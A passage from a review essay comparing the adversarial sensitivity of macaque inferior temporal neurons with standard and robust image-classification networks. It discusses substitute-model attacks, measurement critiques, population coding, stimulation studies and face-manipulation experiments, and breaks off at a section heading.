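Normalised adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in response that perturbations of a given budget cause, divided by the standard deviation of responses to clean photographs. Suppose that a site fires at 80 Hz to a clean photograph and that its responses to clean photographs have a standard deviation of 40 Hz. Three perturbations with ε = 1 change the rate to 95, 60 and 84 Hz. The largest change is 20 Hz, so the normalised sensitivity is 20/40 = 0.5. Now suppose that a network unit has an activation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If an attack with the same budget raises the activation to 2.6, the change is 2.0 and the normalised sensitivity is 5. Relative to its usual variation, the unit is ten times as sensitive as the site, although its raw change is numerically only a tenth as large.

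### Attacking neurons through a substitute model

For a network unit, PGD can find the maximum in the formula, or something close to it, because the unit's gradient is available. Guo and colleagues ran 250 steps of PGD from each of 100 starting points, which comes to 25,000 steps for one search. For a neuron they needed a substitute model, a network fitted to the recorded neurons and attacked in their place. Theirs was the model based on layer 4.0 of a robust ResNet-50. They then ran a loop over six days:

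1. Fit the substitute model, so that it predicts each site's response to an image.
2. Run PGD on the model to find perturbations, within a set budget, that change the predicted response of a chosen site as much as possible.
3. Show the clean and the perturbed images to the macaque, for 100 milliseconds each, and record from IT.
4. Add the new responses to the data, refit the model and attack it again.

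Refitting matters because PGD exploits a model's mistakes. A model trained only on ordinary photographs is least reliable on images unlike them, and a search for extreme predictions tends to produce such images. Some of the predicted changes then fail to appear in the monkey. Once those failures are added to the training data, the model stops predicting changes for images of that kind, and the next search produces different images.

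Recording time limits how many perturbations experimenters can test. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe the timing in a later experiment from the same laboratory, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). Each trial showed eight images and took about 2.4 seconds, including pauses, and each image typically appeared 40 times. A five-hour session at that pace allows about 60,000 presentations, or 1,500 different images. If experimenters also want to cover several sites, several budgets and clean images for comparison, they can test only a handful of perturbations for each combination.

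### Why the figure for IT is a lower bound

As with any such search, the largest effect found is a lower bound on the site's true sensitivity. The gap between the two depends mainly on the substitute model.

For a small perturbation, the change in response is roughly the dot product of the perturbation with the site's own gradient, g. An attacker who knew g could produce a change of ε‖g‖. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient instead gets

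$$|\Delta r| \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 0.5, the site is really twice as sensitive as the experiment suggests. If it is 0.1, the site is ten times as sensitive. Nobody knows the angle for a real IT site.

Gaziv and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used the same robust backbone and layer as Guo and colleagues, fitted it to responses to more than 10,000 photographs, and tested the resulting perturbations the next day. The models predicted responses to new photographs well, with average accuracies of 0.65 to 0.79 after correction for noise, but overestimated how strongly the perturbations would drive the neurons. To measure how much of this shortfall came from the fitting alone, the team ran a simulation in which units from the backbone network replaced the monkey. Even with as much data as all of ImageNet,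 the ratio of intended effect to side effects on other units was five times lower than predicted. That ratio is not sensitivity, but a fitted model that works this imperfectly on units from its own network has probably missed some of the best perturbations for a neuron.

Noise could push the estimate the other way. If a site averages ten spikes per showing, with the trial-to-trial variation of a random (Poisson) process, and a perturbation has no effect on it, the two averages after 40 repeats of each image will still differ by a little over half a spike on average. Because the definition uses the absolute value, that difference counts as sensitivity. Taking the maximum increases the error, since the largest difference among 20 such perturbations would be about 1.5 spikes, or 15 Hz in a 100-millisecond window.

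Guo and colleagues therefore used an estimator that keeps noise from inflating the result. One general way to do this is to pick the most effective perturbation and the direction of its effect from one set of trials, then measure the effect on another set, where a chance difference is unlikely to recur. Gaziv and colleagues used the signed shift in the intended direction, where chance rises and falls cancel out. For side effects, which have no sign, they estimated the contribution of noise from the repeats and subtracted it. Without some such step, noise alone would make a site look sensitive, and the claim of a lower bound would fail.

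### What the recordings showed

Units in the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the 21 IT sites. To that extent, the traditional view of primate vision was right. But adversarial training, which does not copy the brain, had already made units in two robust networks slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The researchers also tested how large a perturbation is needed to reverse a site's preferences. They started with images from categories that a site responded to weakly and computed perturbations to raise its firing. At a perturbation budget (ε) of about 2.5 to 4, these images drove the site as strongly as images from its preferred categories. At ε = 10, they raised firing to 310 Hz, compared with 216 Hz for the preferred categories. One site that fired most to photographs of pressure gauges responded even more strongly to slightly perturbed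 photographs of dogs.

Two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so a budget of 2.5 to 4 covers only 2% to 3% of the way from a dog to a gauge. This comparison has an advantage over normalised sensitivity because it measures each site against its own responses and does not depend on the standard deviation. "Preferred" here means only the category with the strongest response among those tested. The result does not mean that the site was a gauge detector, or that the monkey saw a gauge instead of a dog.

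To find out whether people can see such changes, the team tested them on perturbations with ε = 1. People detected these 51% of the time, about what they would score by guessing between two answers. How much this rules out depends on the number of trials. A score of 51% is compatible with a true rate of 41% to 61% if there were 100 trials, and 48% to 54% if there were 1,000. These perturbations change each value by less than one step out of 255 on average, and their ε is well below the 2.5 to 4 at which preferences reversed. The test therefore supports the claim that IT sites respond to changes people cannot see, but it does not show that the reversals were invisible.

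In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) applied nearly the same sensitivity measure to models of human brain areas. In their pilot tests, perturbations with ε = 5 were below the threshold at which people noticed noise. That threshold may not carry over to the monkey experiment, because perturbations of equal length can differ greatly in visibility. A perturbation made with a robust network tends to alter recognisable parts of the picture, and people may find such changes easier or harder to notice than fine noise.

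The later study by Gaziv and colleagues, which included six recording experiments in three monkeys, supports the claim that slight changes can have large effects on IT. Its aim was harder than the earlier study's because the perturbation had to raise the firing of chosen sites without changing the firing of the other recorded sites. In one experiment, the team targeted three sites in turn, using 50 photographs for each.

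| Target site | Range over clean photographs (Hz) | Average over perturbed photographs (Hz) | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

At the first two sites, the average response to the perturbed photographs was higher than the response to any of the 50 clean ones. At the third, it was near the top of the clean range. When the researchers targeted combinations of about ten sites, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations. They describe the image changes as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye, and their search limited side effects on other neurons instead of the size of the image change. The results therefore confirm that subtle changes can easily drive IT, but give little information about how far an image change of a given size shifts the response, which a comparison with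 networks requires.

Guo and colleagues' conference talk was called *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. The title in the published proceedings has "may already be" instead of "are already" and adds "corresponding" before "biological". Both versions have the same abstract, which describes the susceptibility of the IT sites and network units as "comparable" in magnitude. The softer title fits better because the sites and units differed only slightly and the measurement is too uncertain to rank them.

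### Objections to the measurement

Soon after the paper appeared, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) published *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*. They found the main experiment illuminating, and their objections were mostly to what it implies about perception. They also argued that if the cortex represents objects through patterns across large populations of neurons, a small sample may capture little of what matters. They called for larger recordings and for data sets that pool many small ones.

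If sensitivity varies from site to site by about half its average value, the standard error of the average over 21 sites is about 11%. Chance could not then produce a tenfold gap, but it could easily produce a slight difference between IT and the robust networks. Bias is harder to rule out, because experimenters sample only a small part of IT and usually keep only the sites that respond reliably. Gaziv and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.3 between a site's responses to single showings of the same images, which left them with about ten sites per experiment from two or three arrays of 96 electrodes. The excluded sites might be more or less sensitive than the ones they kept.

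The remaining objections, which are not in the published reply, follow from the design of the experiment. Later studies support some of them.

#### Unequal attacks on brain and network

The attacker had the exact gradient for network units but only a substitute model's gradient for neurons. This difference strengthens the main finding in the comparison with robust networks. IT's measured sensitivity was already slightly higher than theirs, and a better attack on the brain could only raise it.

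The tenfold gap between IT and the standard network is less certain. Part of it could come from a weaker attack on IT, and by the formula above, a cosine of 0.1 between the two gradients would account for all of it. Such a low value is plausible. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared models that predicted the same human brain responses about equally well but used different networks. For standard networks, the cosine between the models' most sensitive directions was close to zero. A one-step attack with ε = 5 that strongly disrupted one of these models had little effect on the others. A standard network would therefore also look robust if it could be attacked only through another standard network.

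The monkey experiment had two safeguards that this comparison lacked. Guo and colleagues chose their starting network partly because its perturbations transferred to IT, and they kept correcting the model with responses to perturbed images. A direct check would be to repeat the monkey experiment on a standard network by adding noise to its units' responses, recording as many units as in the real experiment, fitting the same kind of substitute and measuring how much of the network's known sensitivity the attack recovers. Gaziv and colleagues' simulation comes close, but it built both the artificial monkey and the substitute from the same robust network. Without such a check, ten is best read as an upper estimate of the ratio, at least with respect to attack strength.

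#### A robust network on both sides

The attack on IT used a robust network as a substitute for IT, and IT turned out to resemble robust networks. The choice of substitute cannot create false sensitivity, because the final measurement is of real spikes, but it can hide real sensitivity. Adversarial training makes a network ignore many small changes to an image, so an attack based on that network is unlikely to produce those changes. If IT neurons respond strongly to some of them, the experiment would have missed it, and IT would have looked more like a robust network than it is.

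There were still good reasons to use a robust network. Prince and colleagues found that a standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well, but images made with the robust one controlled the neurons much more precisely. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* adds that models which fail to control neurons tend to change fine detail in the image, and that neurons respond less to such changes. Some of these models can still predict which images made with other models will work. These results suggest that IT is fairly insensitive to the fine patterns that disrupt standard networks, but they don't show whether other fine patterns, fitted to the neurons themselves, would affect it more.

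A successful attack also doesn't show that the substitute and the brain work alike. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that perturbations can carry over from robust networks to primate neurons when the two systems correspond only in part. Partial correspondence is enough for a lower bound on a site's sensitivity, since the attack needs to find only some of the directions that change the site's response.

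#### What the standard deviation measures

Dividing by the standard deviation puts neurons and units on one scale, but values on that scale may not be comparable between the two. For example, two network units might each have an activation of either 0 or 2. If one is active for half of all clean images, its standard deviation is 1.0. If the other is active for only 5% of them, its standard deviation is about 0.44. An attack that switches either unit from 0 to 2 moves it across its whole range, but the normalised sensitivity is 2 for the first unit and about 4.6 for the second because the second is active less often.

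The measure exaggerates the sensitivity of penultimate units relative to IT sites if the units are active for fewer images, and understates it if they are active for more. An error of about a factor of two would not remove a tenfold gap, but it could reverse the order of IT and the robust networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that rescaling the responses, either by the standard deviation or by the range, did not significantly change their results. That is only mildly reassuring here, because all their models were predicting the same brain responses, so the distributions being rescaled were probably more alike than those of neurons and network units may be.

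Noise also inflates the standard deviation for neurons, though the effect may be small. At a site with a correlation of 0.3 between single showings, differences between images account for 30% of the variance on a single trial. Averaging over 40 repeats leaves a standard deviation only about 3% too large. With two repeats it would be 47% too large, making the site look less sensitive. Reporting the noise-corrected standard deviation, along with the share of clean images that drive each site or unit strongly, would settle most of these questions.

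#### Several neurons on one electrode

An IT site usually combines several neurons, whereas a penultimate unit is a single network unit. Whether this matters depends on how similar the neurons are. Suppose four equally sensitive neurons share an electrode and respond identically to clean photographs. Their summed response then has four times the standard deviation of one neuron's response. If the perturbations to which they are most vulnerable are at right angles to one another, the gradient of the sum is only twice as long as that of one neuron. The site's normalised sensitivity is therefore half that of each neuron in it.

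The halving disappears if the neurons also share their vulnerable directions, or if their responses to clean photographs are unrelated, because then the standard deviation of the sum only doubles, like the gradient. So in these simple cases, recording several neurons together either doesn't change the estimate or makes IT look more robust than its neurons are. As with the weaker attack, the comparison with robust networks would still hold, but the true gap between IT and standard networks could be smaller than the measured one.

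#### A glance of 100 milliseconds

The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the analysis included no spikes later than 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. Feedback within the visual system might correct some of the disturbance given more time, so the early response may overstate IT's sensitivity in normal viewing. To approximate normal viewing more closely, Gaziv and colleagues showed sequences of crops from larger scenes for about 180 milliseconds each, with only 20 milliseconds between them. The typical shift was 2.9 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from the 3.2 in the usual procedure.

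That result is less informative than it seems, because they still counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds. Visual signals take at least about 70 milliseconds to reach IT, so keeping the image on screen for more than 100 milliseconds can hardly affect those spikes. A proper test would track the response to the same perturbed image over several hundred milliseconds. The early window is still a sensible choice for a comparison with ResNet-50, since the network also processes each image in a single pass without feedback.

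#### Robust networks since 2022

Robust networks have also changed since the comparison. Reznik and colleagues list four recent ones, tested on ImageNet with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of up to about 6 for the whole image. A ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 42.2% of the attacked images correctly. Swin-L, a much larger network with a different design, classified 62.3% correctly. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 79.7% compared with 71.0%. These scores measure the final classification, which can improve without any change in the average sensitivity of the penultimate units, for example if the remaining shifts cancel in the class scores. Repeating Guo and colleagues' attack on the units of Swin-L would show whether units in the best robust networks are now clearly less sensitive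 than IT sites, and it would need no new recordings from monkeys.

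## Whether sensitive neurons mean sensitive perception

A slight change to a photograph can greatly alter the response of a single inferior temporal (IT) site, yet such changes do not seem to make monkeys or people misidentify what the photograph shows. Guo and colleagues present this as a paradox and suggest two explanations. Primate behaviour may also be fragile, which earlier tests could have missed because they used perturbations computed for artificial networks. Or the brain may correct the neurons' errors, either by pooling the responses of many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

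The inference from fragile sites to fragile vision has several steps:

1. Small image changes can shift individual IT sites by a large part of their normal range.
2. The recorded sites are typical of the neurons that the animal uses to recognise objects.
3. One small image change can shift many of these neurons at once, in a pattern that favours a wrong category.
4. Later stages of the brain act on the shifted pattern instead of correcting it.
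5. So a small image change can make the animal mistake one object for another.

The single-site recordings support premise 1 well. Premise 2 is plausible but rests on 21 sites in the main experiment. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, because neither follows from measuring sites one at a time.

### Robust parts and robust wholes

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog doubt that there is a paradox at all. In their 2022 comment they argue that robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They cite a paper on networks that Machiraju co-wrote. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, split a classifier f in two at a hidden layer. One part, h, turns the image into hidden units, and the other, g, turns those units into class scores. The Lipschitz constant L of each part is the most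 that its output can change per unit of change in its input. For the whole network,

$$L_f \le L_g \times L_h.$$

If h magnifies changes at most twofold and g at most threefold, the whole network cannot magnify any change more than sixfold. It may magnify changes much less, because g may barely respond to the shifts that h produces. A robust network can therefore contain sensitive units. Insensitive units do not guarantee robustness, since g could turn a very small shift into a wrong answer.

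Kumari and colleagues also attacked hidden layers of adversarially trained networks directly, including the penultimate layer. They scaled the limit on each attack to the changes that adversarial images cause in the same layer. The later layers then classified less accurately than the whole network did under an ordinary attack on the image. This suggests that the pattern of the shifts matters as well as their size. But part of the extra damage probably arose because the limit applied to the largest shift in any one unit, so a direct attack could push every unit that far, whereas an adversarial image might push only a few.

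These experiments measured how a change in the units affects the answer, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how a change in the image affects the units. Inferring that vision is fragile requires both. In practice, the robustness of a network's inner layers is related to the robustness of its answers. When Kumari and colleagues trained the later layers to resist perturbations too, accuracy under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 rose to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after more of the usual adversarial training. Sensitive units are logically neither necessary nor sufficient for sensitive perception, but this leaves open how well the one predicts the other in a real brain.

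### Whether the paradox needs a few dedicated neurons

Lonnqvist and colleagues also object that the paradox assumes a few neurons code each category. If a monkey recognized gauges by the activity of a handful of "gauge neurons", a dog picture that strongly activated them should look like a gauge to the monkey. There is no reason to expect this if the code is spread over a large population.

The evidence favours a code spread across many neurons. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning to each other. A single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

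But Guo and colleagues do not seem to have assumed that a few neurons determine which object is perceived. They describe IT neurons as representing object identity collectively, and one of their own answers to the paradox is that the brain corrects errors across the population. The dog-and-gauge demonstration does invite the reading that Lonnqvist and colleagues object to, because it describes a site by its preferred category. But the paradox requires only the weaker assumption that a decision drawing on many neurons is easy to disturb if the typical neuron is.

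### From shifts in units to a wrong decision

When a linear readout chooses between categories a and b, its margin is the score for a minus the score for b. If a perturbation changes the units' responses by Δh, the margin changes by (w_a − w_b)·Δh, as the difference between two logits does.

Suppose 100 units have equal weight in this comparison, and their responses to clean images vary independently, each with a standard deviation of σ. Because variances add, the margin's standard deviation is √100 = 10 times that of one weighted unit. Moving one unit by 1σ therefore moves the margin by only 0.1 of its standard deviation. Moving all 100 units by 1σ, each in the direction that shifts the margin toward b, moves it by 100/10 = 10 standard deviations. If each unit instead moves by 1σ in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 1 standard deviation.

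Very small shifts can also add up. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. If they all moved together by 0.1σ each, the margin would move by 0.1 × √2,048, or about 4.5 standard deviations.

| Which units move | 100 units, 1σ each | 2,048 units, 0.1σ each |
|---|---|---|
| One unit only | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| All, in random directions | about 1 | about 0.1 |
| All, in step | 10 | 4.5 |

Each entry is the shift in the margin, in standard deviations of the margin. The average sensitivity of single units cannot distinguish the rows.

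Whether a shift changes the decision depends on how far the image was from the boundary. Suppose the average responses to a and b differ by 0.4σ in each of the 100 units, with σ now measured within a category. The two categories are then 4 standard deviations apart on the margin, and the boundary is 2 standard deviations from the centre of each. For a typical image, a 1σ shift in one unit would not change the decision, and random shifts of that size in all 100 units usually would not either. Shifting every unit by 1σ in the direction that moves the image towards the boundary would change it.

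An attacker cannot always produce that last case, because all the units share one perturbation budget. Suppose the budget is just enough to move any single unit by 1σ, and the units' gradients are at right angles to one another. To move all 100, the attacker has to divide the perturbation among 100 directions. Each direction gets 1/√100 of the length, so each unit moves by 0.1σ. Together they shift the margin by 1 standard deviation, which makes the pooled readout exactly as sensitive as one unit on the normalised scale.

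Pooling still helps in this case, but by separating the categories. The categories are 4 standard deviations apart on the margin and only 0.4 apart in any single unit, so an attack that would change a decision based on one unit doesn't change the pooled decision. If all the gradients point the same way, with signs that match the weights, the attacker can shift every unit by the full 1σ and pooling gives no protection.

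With v = w_a − w_b, and gᵢ for the gradient of unit i's response rᵢ, the normalised sensitivity of a readout to a small perturbation is roughly

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{readout}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\big\|\sum_i v_i\,g_i\big\|}{\mathrm{SD}\big(\sum_i v_i\,r_i\big)}.$$

As with several neurons on one electrode, the numerator grows if neurons share vulnerable directions, and the denominator grows if they respond alike to clean images, provided the weights do not make their responses cancel. IT neurons must share vulnerable directions to some extent, because about 10 million neurons send signals out of IT and a 224 × 224 colour image has only 150,528 mutually perpendicular directions. But IT neurons also share much of their response to clean images, so shared vulnerable directions alone do not show that the pooled readout is fragile.

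#### Spread-out codes under attack

In networks, whether spreading a code over many neurons makes it safer, as is often thought, depends on the kind of disturbance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how selectively individual units responded to classes. They scored each unit from 0, for equal average responses to all classes, to 1, for a response to only one class. By adding this score to the training objective or subtracting it, they could concentrate class information in selective units or spread it out.

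Spreading the code out across units made networks more robust to ordinary image corruptions but less robust to white-box attacks. The accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%. Leavitt and Morcos found that sensitivity varied less between units and between images in the networks with spread-out codes. They infer that the units take part more consistently and so give an attacker a larger attack surface.

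The arithmetic above suggests one possible explanation. An ordinary corruption tends to shift units in unrelated directions, so pooling averages the shifts out, but an attack shifts them in a coordinated way that pooling more units doesn't cancel. These networks were trained on small images, so they provide little evidence about how IT neurons share vulnerabilities. They do show that a distributed code is not enough to explain why primates would be safe from attacks.

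#### Noise as protection

Another possible defence is noise in the neurons themselves. Experimenters average this noise out over repeated showings, but an animal has to decide from a single look, and the usual variation in spike counts can then hide a small shift.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding response noise like that of biological neurons made networks less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The noise caused the network's responses to clean and perturbed images to overlap. It also made auditory networks more robust, but there was a trade-off because noise affects performance on clean inputs too. Noise could be the correction that Guo and colleagues have in mind, but its effect would be limited because independent noise averages out over a large population, as random shifts do, while a coordinated shift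 remains.

### Moving several IT sites in a chosen direction

Gaziv and colleagues came closer to testing whether one image change can move several neurons in a chosen pattern. They treated the responses of about ten IT sites as a point in a space with one dimension per site. Raising one site's response moves the point along one axis, and raising several together moves it diagonally. They used PGD on the fitted model to search for image changes that would push the point as far as possible in a chosen direction, with a heavy penalty for predicted movement in any other direction above a small allowance.

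The typical shift of 2.7σ for combinations of sites comes from four of the team's six experiments. σ is the standard deviation of responses to natural images, corrected for correlations between sites, and a range of 4σ covers about 95% of a site's normal responses. For single images, the intended movement was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. When the researchers averaged the movement over photographs before calculating the ratio, it rose to 4.9, because the side effects varied in direction between photographs and partly cancelled.

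These ratios compare the intended movement with the typical side effect in each remaining dimension. With ten sites there are nine other dimensions, so the total unintended movement is √9 = 3 times the typical side effect. For single images it is about 3 × 2.7/2.6, or 3.1σ, slightly more than the intended 2.7σ, so the point moved at roughly 50° to the target direction. Averaging over photographs reduces the angle to about 30°. The unintended movement affects a readout only if the readout gives weight to directions other than the target.

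Each target combined up to five of the ten sites, so a shift of 2.7σ along it is also a shift in a small pooled readout. The shifts for single sites were 3.5σ to 5.4σ. The comparison is rough, partly because 24 of the 40 combined directions were ones the model had ranked as easiest. Still, some sensitivity remained after pooling a few sites, as one would expect if their vulnerable directions were at right angles or partly shared.

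The sites were not free to move independently. When the researchers allowed no side effects, the model could not find any effective perturbation. The sites were also much easier to move in some directions than in others, and the model predicted the order of difficulty fairly well. An attacker who wants a wrong answer needs movement in the particular direction that separates two categories, but the directions tested here were arbitrary combinations of sites. In one experiment, the team spread the MIT logo over 11 target directions in a group of six sites, and a heat map of the recorded changes showed a recognisable logo.

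The model also predicted that no fixed pattern would work on every photograph. When the search had to use the same perturbation across photographs, the perturbation produced no net shift in the intended direction, so the team computed a new one for each image. Standard photo-enhancement effects also did little. These results may help explain why such sensitivity causes no obvious trouble in everyday life, since the right pattern would have to coincide by chance with the right scene.

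These experiments support premise 3 for small groups of sites, but they don't show whether it holds for IT as a whole. Ten electrodes are a tiny sample, and the perturbations presumably changed the activity of many unrecorded neurons. Gaziv and colleagues note that activity in IT probably varies along at least 1,000 independent dimensions, and say that their results apply most safely to populations of the size they studied.

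### Many neural states, one percept

The perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, but the recorded sites responded to them very differently. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that the neural code may be degenerate, meaning that many states of IT may correspond to nearly the same percept.

The final layer of a classifier is a clear case of degeneracy. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units, but its probabilities depend only on the 999 independent differences between its logits. The units can therefore move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing any probability. A perturbation could shift individual units by several standard deviations along these directions without affecting the classification. In IT, the equivalent would be activity that later areas don't use to identify an object.

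If IT is degenerate in this way, both the sensitivity of its neurons and the stability of perception are real, and no error correction is needed to reconcile them. Degeneracy would also undermine a common test of brain models. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a model of brain responses should not change its predictions when an image change is imperceptible to people. But if neurons' responses could change greatly while the percept stayed the same, a model's sensitivity to such changes would not by itself make it wrong. Their other evidence, that perturbations from robust models transfer better to other models, does not depend on assuming that imperceptible changes leave neurons' responses unchanged.

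There are two possible explanations besides degeneracy. The altered activity may have been too small a part of the whole population's activity to change what the monkey saw. Or the monkey may have seen a change even if the researchers did not, since they could study the pictures for as long as they liked, while the monkey had a tenth of a second, and the perturbations targeted the monkey's neurons rather than theirs.

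The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it did not measure behaviour. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a dot, not name an object or report a difference. Gaziv and colleagues leave tests of perception to future work. They also suggest that other areas connected to IT, such as the prefrontal cortex or the amygdala, might use parts of its activity that have little effect on what the animal sees. An image change could then affect one of those areas while the picture still looked the same.

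### Changing IT activity directly

Premise 4 is easier to test by changing IT activity directly, rather than through the eye. If later stages removed every local disturbance, stimulating a small part of IT should not change an animal's behavior.

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found that monkeys can detect stimulation of their inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They used a virus to make IT neurons in two macaques sensitive to light, and placed an array of small LEDs over the area. Each LED activates about a cubic millimetre of cortex. On each trial, the monkey looked at a picture that changed for 150 milliseconds. On half the trials, an LED came on during the change, and the monkey had to report whether the LED had come on. After training, both animals were right about 90% of the time. In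 earlier work by the same group, monkeys could not detect light over cortex without the virus.

The team then searched for pictures that resembled the effect of the stimulation:

1. An image generator produced hundreds of altered versions of a starting picture.
2. The monkey saw them, with and without stimulation.
3. A program selected the versions that most often led the monkey to report stimulation when there was none.
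4. The generator made variations on these, and the cycle began again.

Each final picture took about five rounds and 30,000 to 50,000 trials. On average, the monkeys reported stimulation on 70% of unstimulated trials with the final pictures, compared with about 3% to 6% with randomly altered ones, even though they lost a reward for each false report. Stronger stimulation led to final pictures that differed more from the starting one. This is good evidence that activity in a small part of IT changes what a monkey sees, and that later areas do not simply cancel it.

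The results also count against the idea that each group of neurons stands for one feature. Final pictures from the same cortical location but different starting pictures had no obvious element in common. When Shahbazi and colleagues ran the final pictures through an object detector, 82% of the object labels also applied to the starting picture. The new labels overlapped no more within a location than between locations. The effect of the same extra activity thus depended on what the monkey was looking at, as one would expect if the brain interprets each neuron in the context of the others. At the front of the stimulated area, the changes also tended to preserve the object's identity. A disturbance can therefore be visible without making one object look like another, which is a reason to distinguish noticing a change from misidentifying an object.

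Stimulation can also bias choices between objects, though the evidence is mixed from experiments in which researchers used a network to choose the targets. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, applied small electric currents to IT in two macaques. They first trained networks whose units lie on a sheet, as neurons do in cortex, and matched positions on the sheet to the implanted electrodes. For each site, they generated sequences of seven images that gradually changed the site's response. The monkey saw one image from a sequence and chose which end of the sequence it resembled. The researchers simulated stimulation in the network to predict which combinations of electrode and images would shift the choices most.

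| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Average shift in choices | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

Each experiment therefore supports one half of the claim but not the other. The second included only one animal because the signal from the other's implants had deteriorated, and Mehrer and colleagues did not have time to compare their chosen sites and images with a random selection. The results suggest that a model can help to steer behaviour through IT, but they need repeating. A further complication is that, according to *It is not just the category* (Kumar, Mergan and Vogels, 2022), the behavioural effects of electrical stimulation in monkeys depend on "a complex interplay of factors".

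Mehrer and colleagues describe similar evidence from a human patient with epilepsy who had electrodes over high-level visual cortex. When researchers stimulated a face-selective region, the patient saw illusory faces on top of whatever was in view.

All this makes complete correction after IT unlikely, but it does not show that an adversarial image would have the same effect as stimulation. An LED drives many neighbouring neurons together, in a pattern that perhaps no image could produce. Shahbazi and colleagues also could not record how much the neurons' firing changed. An image perturbation acts through the retina and the earlier visual areas, so it may affect fewer neurons, or change their activity in ways that cancel out in the decision. Partial correction after IT is therefore still possible, and the decision may also give little weight to the shifted activity.

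### From visual categories to moral concepts

In an online discussion of the experiment by Guo and colleagues, one reader extended the result to moral concepts. The experiment had found that a monkey's visual neurons are about as easy to disturb as units in a robust network. The reader added that the human cortex has much the same structure in the areas for vision, language and abstract thought. The reader concluded that a person's concepts of "good" or "ethical" should be about as robust as their concepts of "dog" and "snake", and that a machine could learn moral concepts at least as robust as a person's. The reader also warned that someone who optimised a person's surroundings to excite the brain's "virtue detector" could make that person feel virtuous when they were not.

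The first step equates the sensitivity of single sites with that of a concept, which depends on how the brain combines many neurons. The appeal to a common structure is weaker still. A standard and a robust ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but training made their penultimate units differ about tenfold in sensitivity. Two areas of cortex with the same structure could differ as much after learning different things. Moral situations also have no obvious equivalent of the ℓ2 norm, so it is unclear what a "small" change to one would be. People usually have longer than a tenth of a second to think about them, too.

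A machine as robust as a person could still have different concepts. Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers on images designed to make two of them disagree, and each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would. A network could have a concept of "good" that is very hard to disturb and still apply it to the wrong things.

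## The same altered images shown to monkeys, people and networks

Recordings from about ten IT sites in monkeys that only look at a dot cannot show whether altering an image both shifts neurons to the response pattern of a wrong category and changes what an observer reports. To test both, one group altered pictures until a model of face-selective neurons responded as it would to a chosen wrong category. They then showed the pictures to monkeys and people and compared the results with those of networks.

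The versions of this study differ a good deal. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) stated in the abstract of *Adversarial images for the primate brain* that the altered images fooled monkeys and humans "at the behavioral level". The third version, from March 2022, is titled *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, and its abstract mentions only monkey neurons and human behaviour. The original claim about monkeys was based on tests in which two monkeys sorted the images on a touchscreen, but the revision reports neural responses for monkeys and choices for people.

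### Ways to alter a face

The revision covers changes from a human face to a monkey face, from a monkey face to a human face, and from a noise pattern to a face. Some of the altered images were made by interpolation, which blends an image with one from the target category. Others came from CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, with the constraint that translating an image there and back restores it. The team also attacked 14 artificial networks without using brain data, as well as a substitute model that imitated face neurons.

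The first version describes how the substitute worked. The team recorded from 22 neurons of one macaque, monkey P, in a part of IT that responds strongly to faces. They took ResNet-101, trained it further on human and monkey faces, and fitted weighted sums of the features in its last convolutional layer to the neurons' responses to a few thousand pictures of objects. On pictures left out of the fitting, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.70. To turn a human face into a monkey face, the search then changed the pixels step by step to reduce

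$$L(x)=\|M(x)-T\|_2^2+V(x).$$

M(x) is the list of 22 responses the model predicts for picture x, and T is the neurons' average response to 300 monkey faces. V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps fine-grained noise from dominating the picture. The attack on ResNet-101 itself had no such term, so it could use the fine patterns that fool standard networks most easily.

This goal is also harder than changing one site's response as much as possible, because all 22 predicted responses have to approach set values, and some presumably have to fall. In preliminary work, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations usually lower activity in IT by less than they raise it.

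### Results for neurons and people

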